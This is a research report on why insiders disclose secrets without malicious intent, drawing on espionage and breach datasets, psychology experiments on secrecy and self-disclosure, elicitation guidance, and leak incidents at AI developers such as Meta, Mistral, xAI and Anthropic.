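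Beginning in September 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, ranging from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. The punishments ranged up to non-judicial punishment, which is military discipline without a trial, according to Task & Purpose's *Wing commander relieved over Teixeira classified document leak*. The Guard also relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and permanently removed the suspended commander of Teixeira's squadron. The Air Force had already reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other units, and it promised clearer rules on reporting and tighter enforcement of need-to-know.

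Supervisors now have a strong reason not to stay silent. But the three who stayed silent feared what security officials would do to a colleague, and punishing them doesn't remove that fear. It could even confirm it, since a whole group lost its work in the response. Supervisors would find it easier to report a nosy technician if the usual result were a conversation and narrower permissions. Organisations have tested reporting schemes that try to reduce the risks of speaking up.

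## Collections of cases: how often insiders disclose without malice

Jack Teixeira shared secrets to impress his friends, and some War Thunder players posted manuals to win arguments, but these cases don't show how common such disclosures are compared with spying. Hess had no count to support his belief that ego causes more leaks than anything else. Several organisations do count cases, and their figures make it possible to test the broader claim that insiders reveal secrets more often through vanity, arguments or carelessness than through espionage.

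### Vanity among people who spied

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US defence department, has for decades collected cases of Americans who spied against their country. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 of them. Most of these people had been convicted, but the report also includes some who defected, died or received immunity before a verdict, as long as the evidence of espionage was clear. Coders used press accounts, biographies and other published sources to choose each person's strongest motive and note any others.

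| Motive | Strongest motive, all 209 people | Any part, 67 people who began in 1990 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties (commitment to another country or cause) | 52 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 27 | 20 |
| Ingratiation (winning another person's favour) | 19 | 22 |
| Coercion | 5 | 2 |
| Thrills | 2 | 5 |
| Recognition or ego | 2 | 18 |

Recognition was the strongest motive for only two of the 209 people, but it was a contributing motive much more often. It played some part for more than a quarter of those who began in 1990 or later, and ingratiation did for a third. Herbig gives lower percentages because she divides by the number of motives, not people. Recognition was a motive for 18 people in this group, up from two among those who began before 1980. Fuller sources may explain some of the increase, since coders found about two motives per person in the later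 group and only one and a half in the earlier one, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it.

Herbig's motive categories cover more than vanity. Recognition includes wanting a promotion as well as privately enjoying the role of expert for someone powerful. Ingratiation includes people who helped a husband or lover to spy. Donald Keyser, for example, was helping his lover with her graduate research, and she turned out to work for a foreign intelligence service. The closest match to status-driven disclosure is John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who acted as an expert source for journalists. In Herbig's view, he got carried away with the role and gave them the names of CIA officers. But he also told reporters how the agency interrogated terrorist suspects, a much more natural subject for whistleblowing, and a motive code cannot separate the two disclosures.

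The database leaves out almost everyone who talks without spying. Only seven of the 209 people in it are there because of leaks, and that number depends heavily on how often prosecutors bring leak cases. The Obama administration prosecuted roughly a dozen leakers, more than all its predecessors since 1945 combined. Before that, leaks almost never reached a court. Between 2005 and 2009 the Justice Department received 153 referrals about leaks, opened 26 cases and identified 14 suspects, and none of this led to an indictment.

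That is about 30 suspected leaks a year, compared with the two or three people a year who began spying in Herbig's most recent group. The comparison is rough, because referrals are only suspicions, the database entries are well-documented cases, and neither count includes undetected spies. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that leaks are more common than known spying. It is not known how many of those leakers were showing off and how many were pushing a policy or exposing a wrong.

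### Carelessness at companies

*Unintentional Insider Threat*, a CERT study by Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, sorts cases in which staff harmed their organisation without malice into four types: accidental disclosure, hacking that got in through a member of staff, lost paper records and lost devices. The list is a useful guide to how carelessness happens, but none of the types covers an engineer who chooses to tell a stranger something. Because the collection includes only unintentional cases, it cannot show how common they are compared with spying. Collections that include only spies have the same limitation.

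Verizon, a US telecoms company, collects both kinds, using anonymised records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurance brokers and police forces. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if data definitely reached someone unauthorised. Insiders played a part in 12% of these breaches.

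Mistakes by insiders caused 1,750 breaches. Staff most often sent data to the wrong recipient, put a database online without proper access controls, or lost something. Insiders who deliberately misused their access caused 766. Even in these cases, the most common motive was convenience (60%). Typically, an employee emailed company data to a personal account to work from home. Money accounted for 33%, espionage and grudges for 4% each, and fun for 2%. If these shares hold for all 766, people who meant no harm caused nearly nine in ten of the insider breaches, and espionage caused about 30.

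The motive figures are less reliable than they appear. Verizon reports the insider's type of job for only 89 of the 766 breaches, so its motive data may also come from a small subset, in which 4% would be a handful of cases. Financial and espionage motives are also hard to separate, because some of the insiders with a financial motive took data to a new employer.

Nearly all (98%) of the mistakes Verizon recorded exposed personal data. Many laws require companies to tell people when their personal data leaks, but no such duty applies when an engineer describes a training method to a friend. Verizon's count therefore consists mostly of mistakes that companies have to report.

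Mistakes fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report to 8% in the 2026 edition, and deliberate misuse fell from 8% to 3%. Verizon has been collecting ransomware and extortion cases in bulk, which increases the total and shrinks every other category's share, so these declines do not show that staff have become more careful. Verizon also attributes part of the fall in misuse to changes in who contributes data and how well they detect insiders.

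A better guide for AI developers may be Verizon's data from software that monitors files leaving company computers, because it does not depend on anyone admitting a breach. Sending work material to unapproved AI services is now the third most common non-malicious violation that this software detects, and its share has quadrupled in a year. Staff most often submit source code, and 3.2% of these violations involve research or technical documents. At an AI developer, the same habit could put unpublished code on a competitor's servers. Many of the policy violations that the software flags probably do no damage, however.

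The research firm Ponemon Institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations about 7,490 incidents for *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which the security vendor DTEX sponsored. Negligence caused 53% of the incidents, malicious insiders 27%, and thieves using stolen credentials 20%. Negligence was also the most common cause in earlier editions, at 63% (Ponemon, 2020) and 55% (Security Magazine, *55% of insider threats come from a negligent or mistaken insider*, 2023).

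The thieves are outsiders. Without them, negligence accounts for two thirds of Ponemon's incidents, close to the 70% of Verizon's insider breaches that are mistakes. The two figures are hard to compare, however, because the studies put different things in similar categories. Ponemon's negligence includes forgetting to install software updates, which discloses nothing in itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* lists "unauthorized disclosure" among the malicious incidents, next to sabotage and fraud. An engineer who boasted about an unreleased model would probably be counted there, so the survey's figure for malice may include status-driven disclosure.

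DTEX benefits if companies worry about insiders, which is a reason for caution about its totals and costs, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the share of incidents caused by negligence rather than malice. The survey's figures are also inconsistent. The average organisation reported 13.8 negligent incidents, 6.3 malicious ones and 5.3 credential thefts, which would make about 9,000 incidents across the sample, not the 7,490 given. Interviewees had to reconstruct these numbers, and people remember an incident that took up a month of work better than a misdirected email. All 354 organisations had suffered at least one serious incident, so the survey cannot show how common such incidents are among companies.

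### Whom people tell

A conversation usually leaves no record, but one about a coming merger can lead to a suspicious share trade. Ahern (2017), in *Information networks*, studied how secrets travel by tracing 1,139 tips among 622 people in the insider-trading cases that US regulators and prosecutors filed between 2009 and 2013. The tippers passed important nonpublic facts about a company to someone who might trade on them.

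Of the 461 pairs of tipper and listener, 35% were friends, 35% business associates and 23% relatives. Half of the pairs lived within 26 miles of each other, and among those where Ahern could find out how they met, 64% had met before college. He used a public-records database to identify relatives and associates whom the tippers could have told but apparently did not. Compared with these people, the listeners were closer in age to the tipper and more often of the same sex.

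Tips tended to go from subordinates to bosses, from younger people to older ones and from children to parents. Ahern suggests that people of lower status were trying to win favour with people of higher status. This is the closest any of these collections comes to measuring status-driven disclosure, and it fits Hess's impression that junior staff leak to feel important. The evidence is still indirect, because tips are also worth money, and bosses and parents may have had more to invest.

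In one of the cases, a credit analyst at the bank UBS learned in March 2007 that a buyer would acquire Kronos, a software company. On 14 March he told a friend, who told his roommate's cousin the same day. By the time of the announcement on 23 March, the news had reached at least eight more people, and the group had made $2.9 million. As in Teixeira's chat group, the original source could not control whom his listeners told.

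Someone who passes on a merger tip risks prosecution, so they have a strong reason to confide only in people they trust. An AI researcher who describes a training technique risks much less and may talk more freely. Teixeira's listeners were people he knew online, and the War Thunder players posted for strangers, so physical distance is a poor guide to disclosure on the internet. The large share of business associates is the more useful result for AI developers, since many of their researchers have friends and former colleagues at competing companies.

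Ahern thinks his sample under-represents small, opportunistic traders and over-represents wealthy executives and fund managers, whose larger trades are more likely to move prices. Listeners who never traded appear only if the tip also reached someone who did, so the sample probably leaves out most casual remarks about mergers.

### Why the counts differ

Each collection has its own entry requirement, which largely determines what a reader can find in it.

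| Collection | How a case gets in | Careless disclosure | Vanity or argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig | Conviction for spying, or clear evidence of it | Excluded | Recognition coded, argument not |
| Greitzer and colleagues | Harm without malice | One of four types | Excluded if deliberate |
| Verizon | A contributor knows of a security incident | 1,750 breaches through mistakes | "Fun" in 2% of misuse breaches |
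| Ponemon Institute | Staff report an insider incident | Part of the 53% for negligence | Probably part of the 27% for malice |
| Ahern | Regulators or prosecutors file a case | Not separated | Tips tend to go to people of higher status |

Detection methods further limit which cases appear in these collections. In Herbig's cases, about three fifths of the known detections came from surveillance or a tip-off, and investigators rarely watch someone who is merely indiscreet. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of staff who resign, which has uncovered many of the breaches in its data. Such a review finds a manager who copied the customer list before joining a competitor, but not one who described the same customers over lunch.

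Spies also pass on information by talking. Meeting in person was by far the most common method among the spies Herbig studied, and 14% of the most recent group relied on memory instead of documents or files. Investigators know about these conversations because they were already pursuing the spy. Almost nobody has a reason to investigate a conversation that involves no spy, even if it reveals just as much.

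This matters more to AI developers than to most companies. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged it highly feasible for every class of attacker to obtain algorithmic insights through people, but these ratings cannot replace the missing counts of disclosures made without malice.

Herbig counts people, Verizon counts breaches and Ponemon counts incidents, so Teixeira's year of posting could be one entry or hundreds. Verizon's contributors report that a small group of employees commits many of a company's policy violations, even the accidental ones. A large number of incidents may therefore involve few people. None of the studies divides its cases by the number of people with access to secrets, so none gives the yearly chance that an insider will disclose something.

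### Frequency and harm

Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure the damage they caused. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who worked with secret codes, spied for 20 years, and PERSEREC was created because of his case. He is one entry in Herbig's database, and a letter mailed to the wrong patient can be one entry in Verizon's.

Ponemon's survey found that negligent and malicious incidents cost almost the same on average, at $747,107 and $742,125. Negligence costs organisations about twice as much over a year only because it happens about twice as often. IBM's 2025 report put the average cost of a malicious insider incident much higher, at $4.92 million, according to Carrier Management (2026). This is probably mostly because IBM counts only data breaches, whereas Ponemon's survey includes any incident that damages an organisation's data, networks or systems. Malicious insider breaches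 did not cost much more than the average breach, which was about $4.5 million that year, judging by the 12% rise to $4.99 million in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026).

These averages are a poor guide to what an AI developer could lose, because Ponemon mainly adds up what organisations spend on investigating, containing and repairing an incident, plus lost working time and revenue. If a rival learns a developer's training technique, the developer may never find out, and so may spend almost nothing on containment.

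Verizon counted 1,750 mistakes and about 30 cases of insider espionage, so espionage does more total harm if the average case does more than about 60 times as much harm as the average mistake. That seems doubtful for a hospital or a shop, but likely for a company whose mistakes mostly expose customer details and whose spies would go after model weights or unreleased methods.

### How far the claim holds

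Careless incidents clearly outnumber espionage. Even if Verizon's contributors had missed nine out of ten cases of insider espionage and no mistakes, mistakes would still be almost six times as common as espionage. The main doubt is whether a pattern found largely in lost personal data applies to research secrets, though the source code that staff send to AI services suggests that it does.

The evidence on vanity is much thinner. A desire for recognition contributes to a fair share of recent spying cases, merger tips tend to go to people of higher status, and leaks seem to be more common than known cases of spying. None of this measures how many people disclose secrets mainly to impress someone, and in Verizon's misuse data the nearest motive, fun, is rarer than espionage. The comparison is harder still because competent spies hide more carefully than boastful engineers and are more likely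 to go undetected.

There is no count of argument-driven disclosures outside the War Thunder forum. All of these collections record a disclosure only after someone else has noticed it, and a person who disclosed something to win an argument has little reason to report it. Some people will admit such disclosures to a researcher who promises anonymity.

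## Experiments and surveys: why people tell secrets

Michael Slepian, a psychologist at Columbia University, asks people what they are hiding, which lets him learn about secrets that nobody has noticed. He and his colleagues asked 1,200 Americans online and 312 picnickers in New York's Central Park about 38 kinds of secret. Scientific American reports that in five of the six studies, respondents had secrets of about 13 of these kinds on average. In about five of the 13, they had a secret that they had told nobody, and in the other eight or so, somebody else knew.

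People also keep secrets for others. Slepian and Katie Greenaway of the University of Melbourne ran three online studies with more than 600 participants. On average, participants were keeping almost 17 secrets for someone else, according to Pursuit, the university's research magazine. An engineer's knowledge of an unreleased model is more like one of these secrets than one of her own, because it is not hers to share.

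The surveys show that more than one person usually knows a secret. They do not measure betrayal, because people who confide their own secrets break no promise. The most common secrets were also about romance and sex, which are very different subjects from training methods.

Slepian and Jessica Salerno found that people are more willing to reveal someone's secret if it offends their own moral values, because they want to see that person punished (Young, 2024, *The psychology of secrets*). At an AI developer, this motive would apply most easily to a dangerous capability finding that the company seemed to be hiding. Disclosing it could be whistleblowing, depending on whom the person told.

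### The relief of telling

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Slepian argues that the hardest part of keeping a secret is being alone with it, because the mind keeps returning to an unresolved problem and nobody else can help. Hiding the secret in conversation is easier, since people are ready for the sensitive moment and it soon ends. When people do confide, they often get emotional support and useful advice, according to a second SPSP article.

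The wish for relief is not among Hess's six types of leak or the motives that Herbig's coders recorded for spies, but it could lead staff at an AI developer to disclose secrets. A tester who finds that a model can help someone make a weapon may knowingly tell her husband because she is frightened, rather than to show off or argue.

Slepian also finds that a confided secret is more of a burden to people who share a social circle with the person who told them, because they have to hide it more often. Many AI researchers socialise with other AI researchers, so they probably have to dodge questions about work more often than a bank's software engineers do. If a rule leaves one tester alone with an alarming result, that tester will be more tempted to tell an outsider than if others in the same compartment could discuss it.

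### What people give up to talk about themselves

The best-known experiments on the pleasure of telling are in *Disclosing information about the self is intrinsically rewarding* (2012), by Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell of Harvard University. They paid volunteers up to four cents to answer each question, and sometimes offered more for a question about another person, such as President Obama, than for one about the volunteer. Many volunteers still chose the questions about themselves and gave up between 17% and 25% of what they could have earned, an average of a cent or less per question.

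Tamir and Mitchell also scanned people's brains. Scientific American's *Our Own Words Enchant Us* reports a sample of 195 volunteers aged 18 to 27. Brain regions that also respond to food and money were more active when people gave their own opinions than when they judged someone else's. The scans are weaker evidence than the payments, because those regions are active in many situations and a scan cannot show how much someone wanted to speak.

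Two further studies tested thinking about oneself separately from telling someone. People gave up money just to think about themselves, and the effect was stronger when they knew that another person would learn their thoughts, according to a passage from the paper quoted in HealthDay's *Self-Disclosure Linked to Activation of Reward in Brain*.

None of these volunteers revealed a secret. The questions were about things like whether they liked snowboarding. The results are relevant to insiders because people who care about their work find it hard to talk about themselves without talking about it. The engineer at the party could hardly have described her past year without mentioning the unreleased model.

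People are also drawn to share information that has nothing to do with them. *The value of sharing information* (Baek et al., 2017) reports on brain scans of people considering New York Times articles. Regions involved in judging value, thinking about oneself and imagining other people's thoughts were all more active when people considered sharing an article than when they considered reading it themselves. The paper interprets this to mean that people enjoy sharing partly because it connects them to others.

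A newspaper article is public, however, and neither Baek nor Tamir varied how exclusive the information was. Their experiments therefore do not test whether people tell a secret more eagerly because few others know it, which is the core of status-driven disclosure. Teixeira's boasting to his chat group and the upward flow of merger tips in Ahern's cases are still better evidence for that. Rarity could also give someone admired for inside knowledge a reason to share less of it, since a fact that everybody has heard no longer impresses anyone.

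### Talking and correcting online

Many people say things online that they would not say in person, which psychologists call online disinhibition. One explanation is that posting takes only a few clicks and the consequences seem remote. *Theoretical conceptualization of online privacy-related decision making* models these decisions as a competition between a deliberate system and an impulsive one. The impulsive system tends to guide the decision when the risks are hard to picture and the reward is close, and a racing heart can strengthen its influence. *Neglecting Long-Term Risks*, a study of social media users, also treats posting as either reflective or impulsive.

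Both works concern personal information, and the model is a theory that still needs testing on workplace secrets. The model fits the War Thunder players quite well, because they were in the middle of an argument they could win within minutes, and prosecution was a distant possibility. It fits Teixeira badly, because posting for more than a year took planning.

The urge to show what one knows does not depend on the internet, since Teixeira also gave in to it at a military briefing. We do not know whether the War Thunder players would have corrected anyone in person, among people who knew their names.

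### Elicitation

Intelligence officers and commercial spies have long relied on these motives. An FBI brochure on elicitation lists ordinary tendencies that a skilled questioner exploits. People want to be polite and helpful, to appear well informed about their profession and to feel appreciated. They tend to gossip, correct others, say more when praised, assume that strangers are honest and underestimate the value of what they know. The list comes from counterintelligence officers' experience and does not rank the tendencies by strength.

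Each of them can produce a conversation that feels normal to the person being questioned.

| Ordinary tendency | What an employee may notice |
|---|---|
| Wanting to seem well informed | A new contact talks as if already briefed and leaves gaps to fill |
| Wanting to correct a mistake | Someone who seems expert keeps repeating an obvious error about the employee's project |
| Returning a confidence | A near-stranger shares something "just between you and me" |
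| Wanting to be helpful | Questions drift from the field in general to one team's work, and declining would feel rude |
| Enjoying praise | A flattering request for an expert opinion turns to unpublished results |
| Underrating what one knows | Every question seems too small to matter, but the same person keeps asking |

Honest people do all of these things too. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024), by researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, points out that successful networking uses many of the same techniques as spying. A friendly researcher at a conference and a collector posing as one may ask identical questions. Staff will often misjudge a stranger's intentions, so a safer habit is to consider only whether the answer is secret. DCSA's *Elicitation* (2025), a bulletin from the US agency that oversees security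 clearances, advises people to deflect, change the subject or be blunt about what they cannot discuss, and then report the approach.

The bulletin lists several such approaches. A collector can invite an expert to contribute to a white paper or joint project, which appeals to the expert's ego and lets the collector test what the expert has access to. Collectors can also build trust over months on gaming forums, through in-game chat and private channels. A collector in Thug Shaker Central could have used Teixeira's offer to take requests without coaxing him.

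*Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes a South Korean consulting firm that advertised for American semiconductor experts to advise unnamed clients at more than $300 an hour. The firm turned out to be a front for China's military. Paid consulting calls are ordinary business, so an expert could have accepted without feeling like a spy.

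In an experiment that MITRE ran and describes in *Economic Espionage*, psychologists posed as a recruiter with links to a foreign adversary and sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company near Washington. They based the three messages on real ones from foreign adversaries and made each more blatant than the last. No more than 39% of the employees reported the messages, and DCSA gives the figure as 35%.

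This figure measures how many employees reported the approach, not how many gave away information. An employee who deleted the messages and told nobody gave nothing away, so the result does not mean that six in ten were vulnerable. It does suggest that security teams hear about a minority of approaches, even when the approach is in writing and looks suspicious. They probably hear about a smaller share of conversations over dinner, where the employee has no message to forward and may not have noticed anything odd.

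### Why research culture adds to the pull

Scientists get credit for publishing a result first. A company that keeps its best methods secret can pay its researchers well, but it cannot give them that credit. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the paper made its eight authors famous in their field. Someone with an equally good idea at a more secretive company cannot prove they had it to outsiders without breaking the rules.

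The temptation is probably strongest when a rival publishes an idea that a researcher had first. She may want to reply that her team has used it for a year, a remark that is both status-driven and argument-driven. Even if she gives no details, readers then know that the method works well enough for a leading developer to keep using it. A competitor might otherwise have spent weeks and a good deal of computing power finding that out.

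Social media offers the same reward daily. Many AI researchers build reputations by posting about their work, and a reputation brings speaking invitations and job offers. A hint about something unreleased is likely to attract more attention than a link to last year's paper.

Conferences bring together people who understand each other's work and came to discuss it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poster sessions, dinners and receptions as natural settings for elicitation because people relax there. For the science behind this, they cite *Accidental Conversations*, a 2025 job aid on elicitation from the Center for Development of Security Excellence (CDSE), which trains US defence staff and contractors. An earlier CDSE guide, *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), has separate sections on trade shows and academic approaches. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that draft talks,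 paper submissions and grant applications may already describe an insight, so staff can disclose it by sending a draft to a friend for comments.

Information can pass between companies through friendships with former colleagues. A friend at another AI developer is one of the few people who can appreciate how clever a new training method is, and their employer is one of the few organisations that can use it.

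Research culture also encourages some secrecy, since many scientists keep quiet about unfinished work for fear that a rival will publish first. NCSC lists results awaiting publication among the things foreign collectors want, which implies that researchers hold some of them back. But academics usually expect to publish eventually. If an AI developer never publishes a method, its researchers keep the habit of wanting to share their work but are never allowed to. Allowing publication after a delay might therefore reduce the temptation to disclose it, although none of these experiments tested that.

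### Trivial secrets and no risk

Tamir and Mitchell's volunteers shared their tastes and opinions, and Baek's considered sharing newspaper articles. None of them risked losing a job, facing a lawsuit or helping a foreign army. Higher stakes presumably make most people more careful, and a preference worth about a cent a question is very weak evidence of what someone would do with a career at risk. But higher stakes can also increase the temptation to tell, because an important secret is more impressive to know and more of a burden to keep. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

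The participants were also unlike the people who hold an AI developer's secrets. *The A to Z of Information Elicitation*, from the British security research centre CREST, notes that most elicitation studies still use undergraduates and that common techniques work less well on people of other ages and cultures. An experienced researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement and had some training may resist questions that a student would answer. But she may also be more vulnerable, because she has real expertise that a questioner can flatter.

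CREST mentions research in which an open window encouraged people to disclose more. The research concerns priming, the idea that small cues change behaviour without people noticing. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce many well-known priming results, so this finding is weak grounds for an AI developer to redesign its meeting rooms.

MITRE's LinkedIn experiment comes closest to real conditions because its subjects were employees at work who did not know about the test. The psychologists measured only whether people reported a stranger, not what they would have told him. A company could test that by sending a friendly impostor to question its own engineers, but it would have to deceive them, and they might trust it less afterwards.

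## Incidents at AI developers

Since 2023, AI companies have lost control of model weights, source code, release plans and access to a restricted model through people who seem to have meant no harm. They had far more at stake than the volunteers in psychology experiments. In the public cases, weights leaked through outside researchers and customers, while the companies' own staff mostly disclosed plans, opinions and code.

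### Weights in other people's hands

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. The next month someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum. CyberScoop reported that the files spread quickly as torrents. Torrent users share pieces of files directly with one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, an AI researcher, compared the leaked copy with the official one and found them identical, according to *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* in Computing.

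Meta has not publicly named whoever posted the link, so any account of the motive is a guess. Shawn Presser, an AI engineer who wrote instructions for downloading the files, thought Meta should have released the model without restrictions instead of limiting it to approved academics. Presser was helping people use files that were already circulating, but someone with approved access may have leaked them because they held the same view. If so, the leak was well meant and had little to do with vanity or winning an argument. It was not whistleblowing, because nobody was reporting a wrong.

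In June 2023, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta about how its leaked LLaMA model could be misused for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a news release from Hawley's office, called the company's vetting minimal and noted that the full model was online within days. Meta's spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company shares such models with researchers to help evaluate them. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, so the leak mainly made such a model widely available a few months before Meta chose to do so.

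The second leak of weights came from a customer. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and users speculated that it came from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The file was a compressed copy that Mistral had watermarked with a hidden mark. Such a mark can show which customer received a copy, but Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used it to trace the leak.

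Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2, but The Decoder reported that it was the strongest open model in most tests and second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 in one benchmark. Mensch did not publicly demand its removal, and left a comment suggesting that the person who posted it might consider attribution.

The description "over-enthusiastic" comes from Mistral, which had a reason to be kind because it wants to keep its customers. The employee has given no public account. Whoever posted the model used a pseudonym, which makes a wish to impress colleagues a less likely motive, although people can also enjoy being admired under a pseudonym.

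In both cases the developer had given the file to people outside the company. Anyone at a customer who can read the weights is an insider, but the developer cannot see what they do with the file, cannot discipline them, and may not know their names. Watermarks help to trace a leak to its source and may deter customers' staff who know about them. Developers can prevent this kind of leak by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers use the model there, though customers' staff can still share their access.

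### Shared access to a restricted model

Anthropic used this arrangement in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of users in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had been using the model regularly since.

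One member of the group that gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group part of the access it needed. The group also needed to work out where the model was, and did so using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Hackers had obtained that information earlier in an unrelated theft from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI.

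A source in the group told Bloomberg that its members were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". Like Teixeira's audience, they shared an interest and met in a private Discord group. But while Teixeira's friends received secrets from him, this group was already looking for them, using bots to search GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The contractor's part was probably closer to letting friends try something exciting than to boasting about having access.

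Nobody has reported an attack by the group using the model. David Lindner, a security executive at the software company Contrast Security, took the episode as a sign that China already had access too, but his only evidence was how easily the group got in. More convincingly, he estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies could probably use Mythos, and thought a leak was bound to happen as Anthropic added more.

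Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic's wording suggests that it may have learned of the problem from the press. If so, the group exposed itself when a member showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, an option Meta did not have with LLaMA.

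### A post and a podcast at xAI

In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted a personal ranking of AI models for writing code. The post, reproduced by Windows Central, put three OpenAI models roughly level at the top, followed by xAI's own then-unreleased Grok 3, marked "expected, tbd".

According to De Kraker, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job. Futurism's *Poster's Paradise* quotes him as saying that the company considered even the words "Grok 3 – TBD" confidential, although Musk had announced the model on the same site more than a month earlier. De Kraker called the post a harmless opinion, refused to delete it and left. When he announced his departure, Musk replied, "That's weird."

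De Kraker seems to have been arguing more than boasting, since a boast would have put his employer's model first. He also wrote that he did not know where Grok 3 would end up, but readers could not be sure that was true. A competitor learns nothing from a stranger's guess about an unreleased model, but an employee's guess may reflect internal test results. xAI could therefore reasonably object to the ranking, but treating the name of a publicly announced model as a secret is much harder to defend.

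De Kraker also mentioned a "very cool" feature he had been working on but would not describe it, because he considered the details truly confidential. He seems to have been trying to follow the rules, but his idea of what was confidential differed from his employer's, much as some War Thunder players thought they were free to share a manual that was already available online.

Another xAI engineer, Sulaiman Ghori, left the company in early 2026 shortly after giving a long podcast interview about his work. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* quotes him as saying that one person with about 20 AI agents was rebuilding the company's main production interfaces, which other programs use to connect to its systems. He also described colleagues asking him why someone listed under him on the staff chart was not at work that day, when the listed person was a "virtual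 employee", an AI.

Wayt and Holmes note in *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers* that AI startups rarely tell such messy stories about their own products. They say Ghori left soon after the podcast came out, but according to the IBTimes UK headline, he lost his job because of it. The timing makes this likely but does not prove it.

Ghori disclosed how xAI works and what it was building, but the damage is hard to identify. Customers may have been uneasy to learn that one person was rebuilding systems they relied on, and rivals got a candid account of how well AI agents perform inside a competitor. Long, friendly conversations like this interview are still risky because a good host wants stories, and an engineer's best stories come from work. Each story can seem harmless, so nobody in the room has a reason to stop.

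### Meta's dismissals

In early 2025 Meta confirmed that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and said it expected to dismiss more. eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot* quotes a spokesperson who said that leaking breaks company policy "no matter the intent". According to Fortune (2025), a Meta executive had sent staff a memo weeks earlier threatening to dismiss leakers, and the memo soon leaked.

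Meta fired 20 employees for sharing confidential information but did not say who they were or what they had disclosed, according to Storyboard18's *Meta cracks down on leaks, fires 20 employees for sharing confidential information* (2025). Leaks that drew attention in the preceding months included details of private meetings, one of them led by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The company was also under pressure over his shift towards President Trump. Some of the 20 may have been protesting, some may have wanted to please a reporter, and a few may have thought they were exposing a wrong. There is no sign that any of them revealed how Meta trains its models.

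A rule that ignores intent is simple to enforce, and it removes the excuse that a person meant well. But it also means outsiders cannot infer motives from Meta's figure. The rule may also make staff less willing to admit a careless mistake, because they can expect no credit for meaning no harm.

### Accidental publication

Anthropic published internal material by mistake twice within a week in March 2026. The first time, two security researchers separately found company documents in a publicly searchable data store. One of them, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found nearly 3,000 unpublished files there that were connected with the company's blog. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the files included a draft announcement of Mythos, plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and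 a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

The draft described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that attackers might soon outpace defenders. This dangerous capability finding reached the public before Anthropic had chosen a date to publish it.

Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error" in setting up the software it used to publish its blog. Security specialists told Nolan that this software made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. Forgetting that step once would expose one file, so the exposure of thousands suggests that many people forgot it or that nobody knew about it. A private default would have protected almost all of the files. Anthropic closed the store to the public after Fortune told it about the problem, and it confirmed that it was testing the model.

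Five days later, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its coding tool, that exposed the tool's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) traces the leak to a debugging file that someone had included by accident. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, which outsiders could evidently open. A user named Chaofan Shou quickly found the leak, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub and begun to analyze it.

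The archive held about 1,900 files, including Claude Code's "harness", the software that tells the model how to use other programs and limits what it does. It contained no model weights. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) explains that part of the product's ability comes from the harness, so competitors could study it to improve their own tools. Axios reported that the code also revealed planned features that Anthropic had not announced. The code leak probably did more commercial damage than the leak of the draft announcement, because Anthropic itself unveiled Mythos a few weeks later, while competitors could keep using what they learned from the code.

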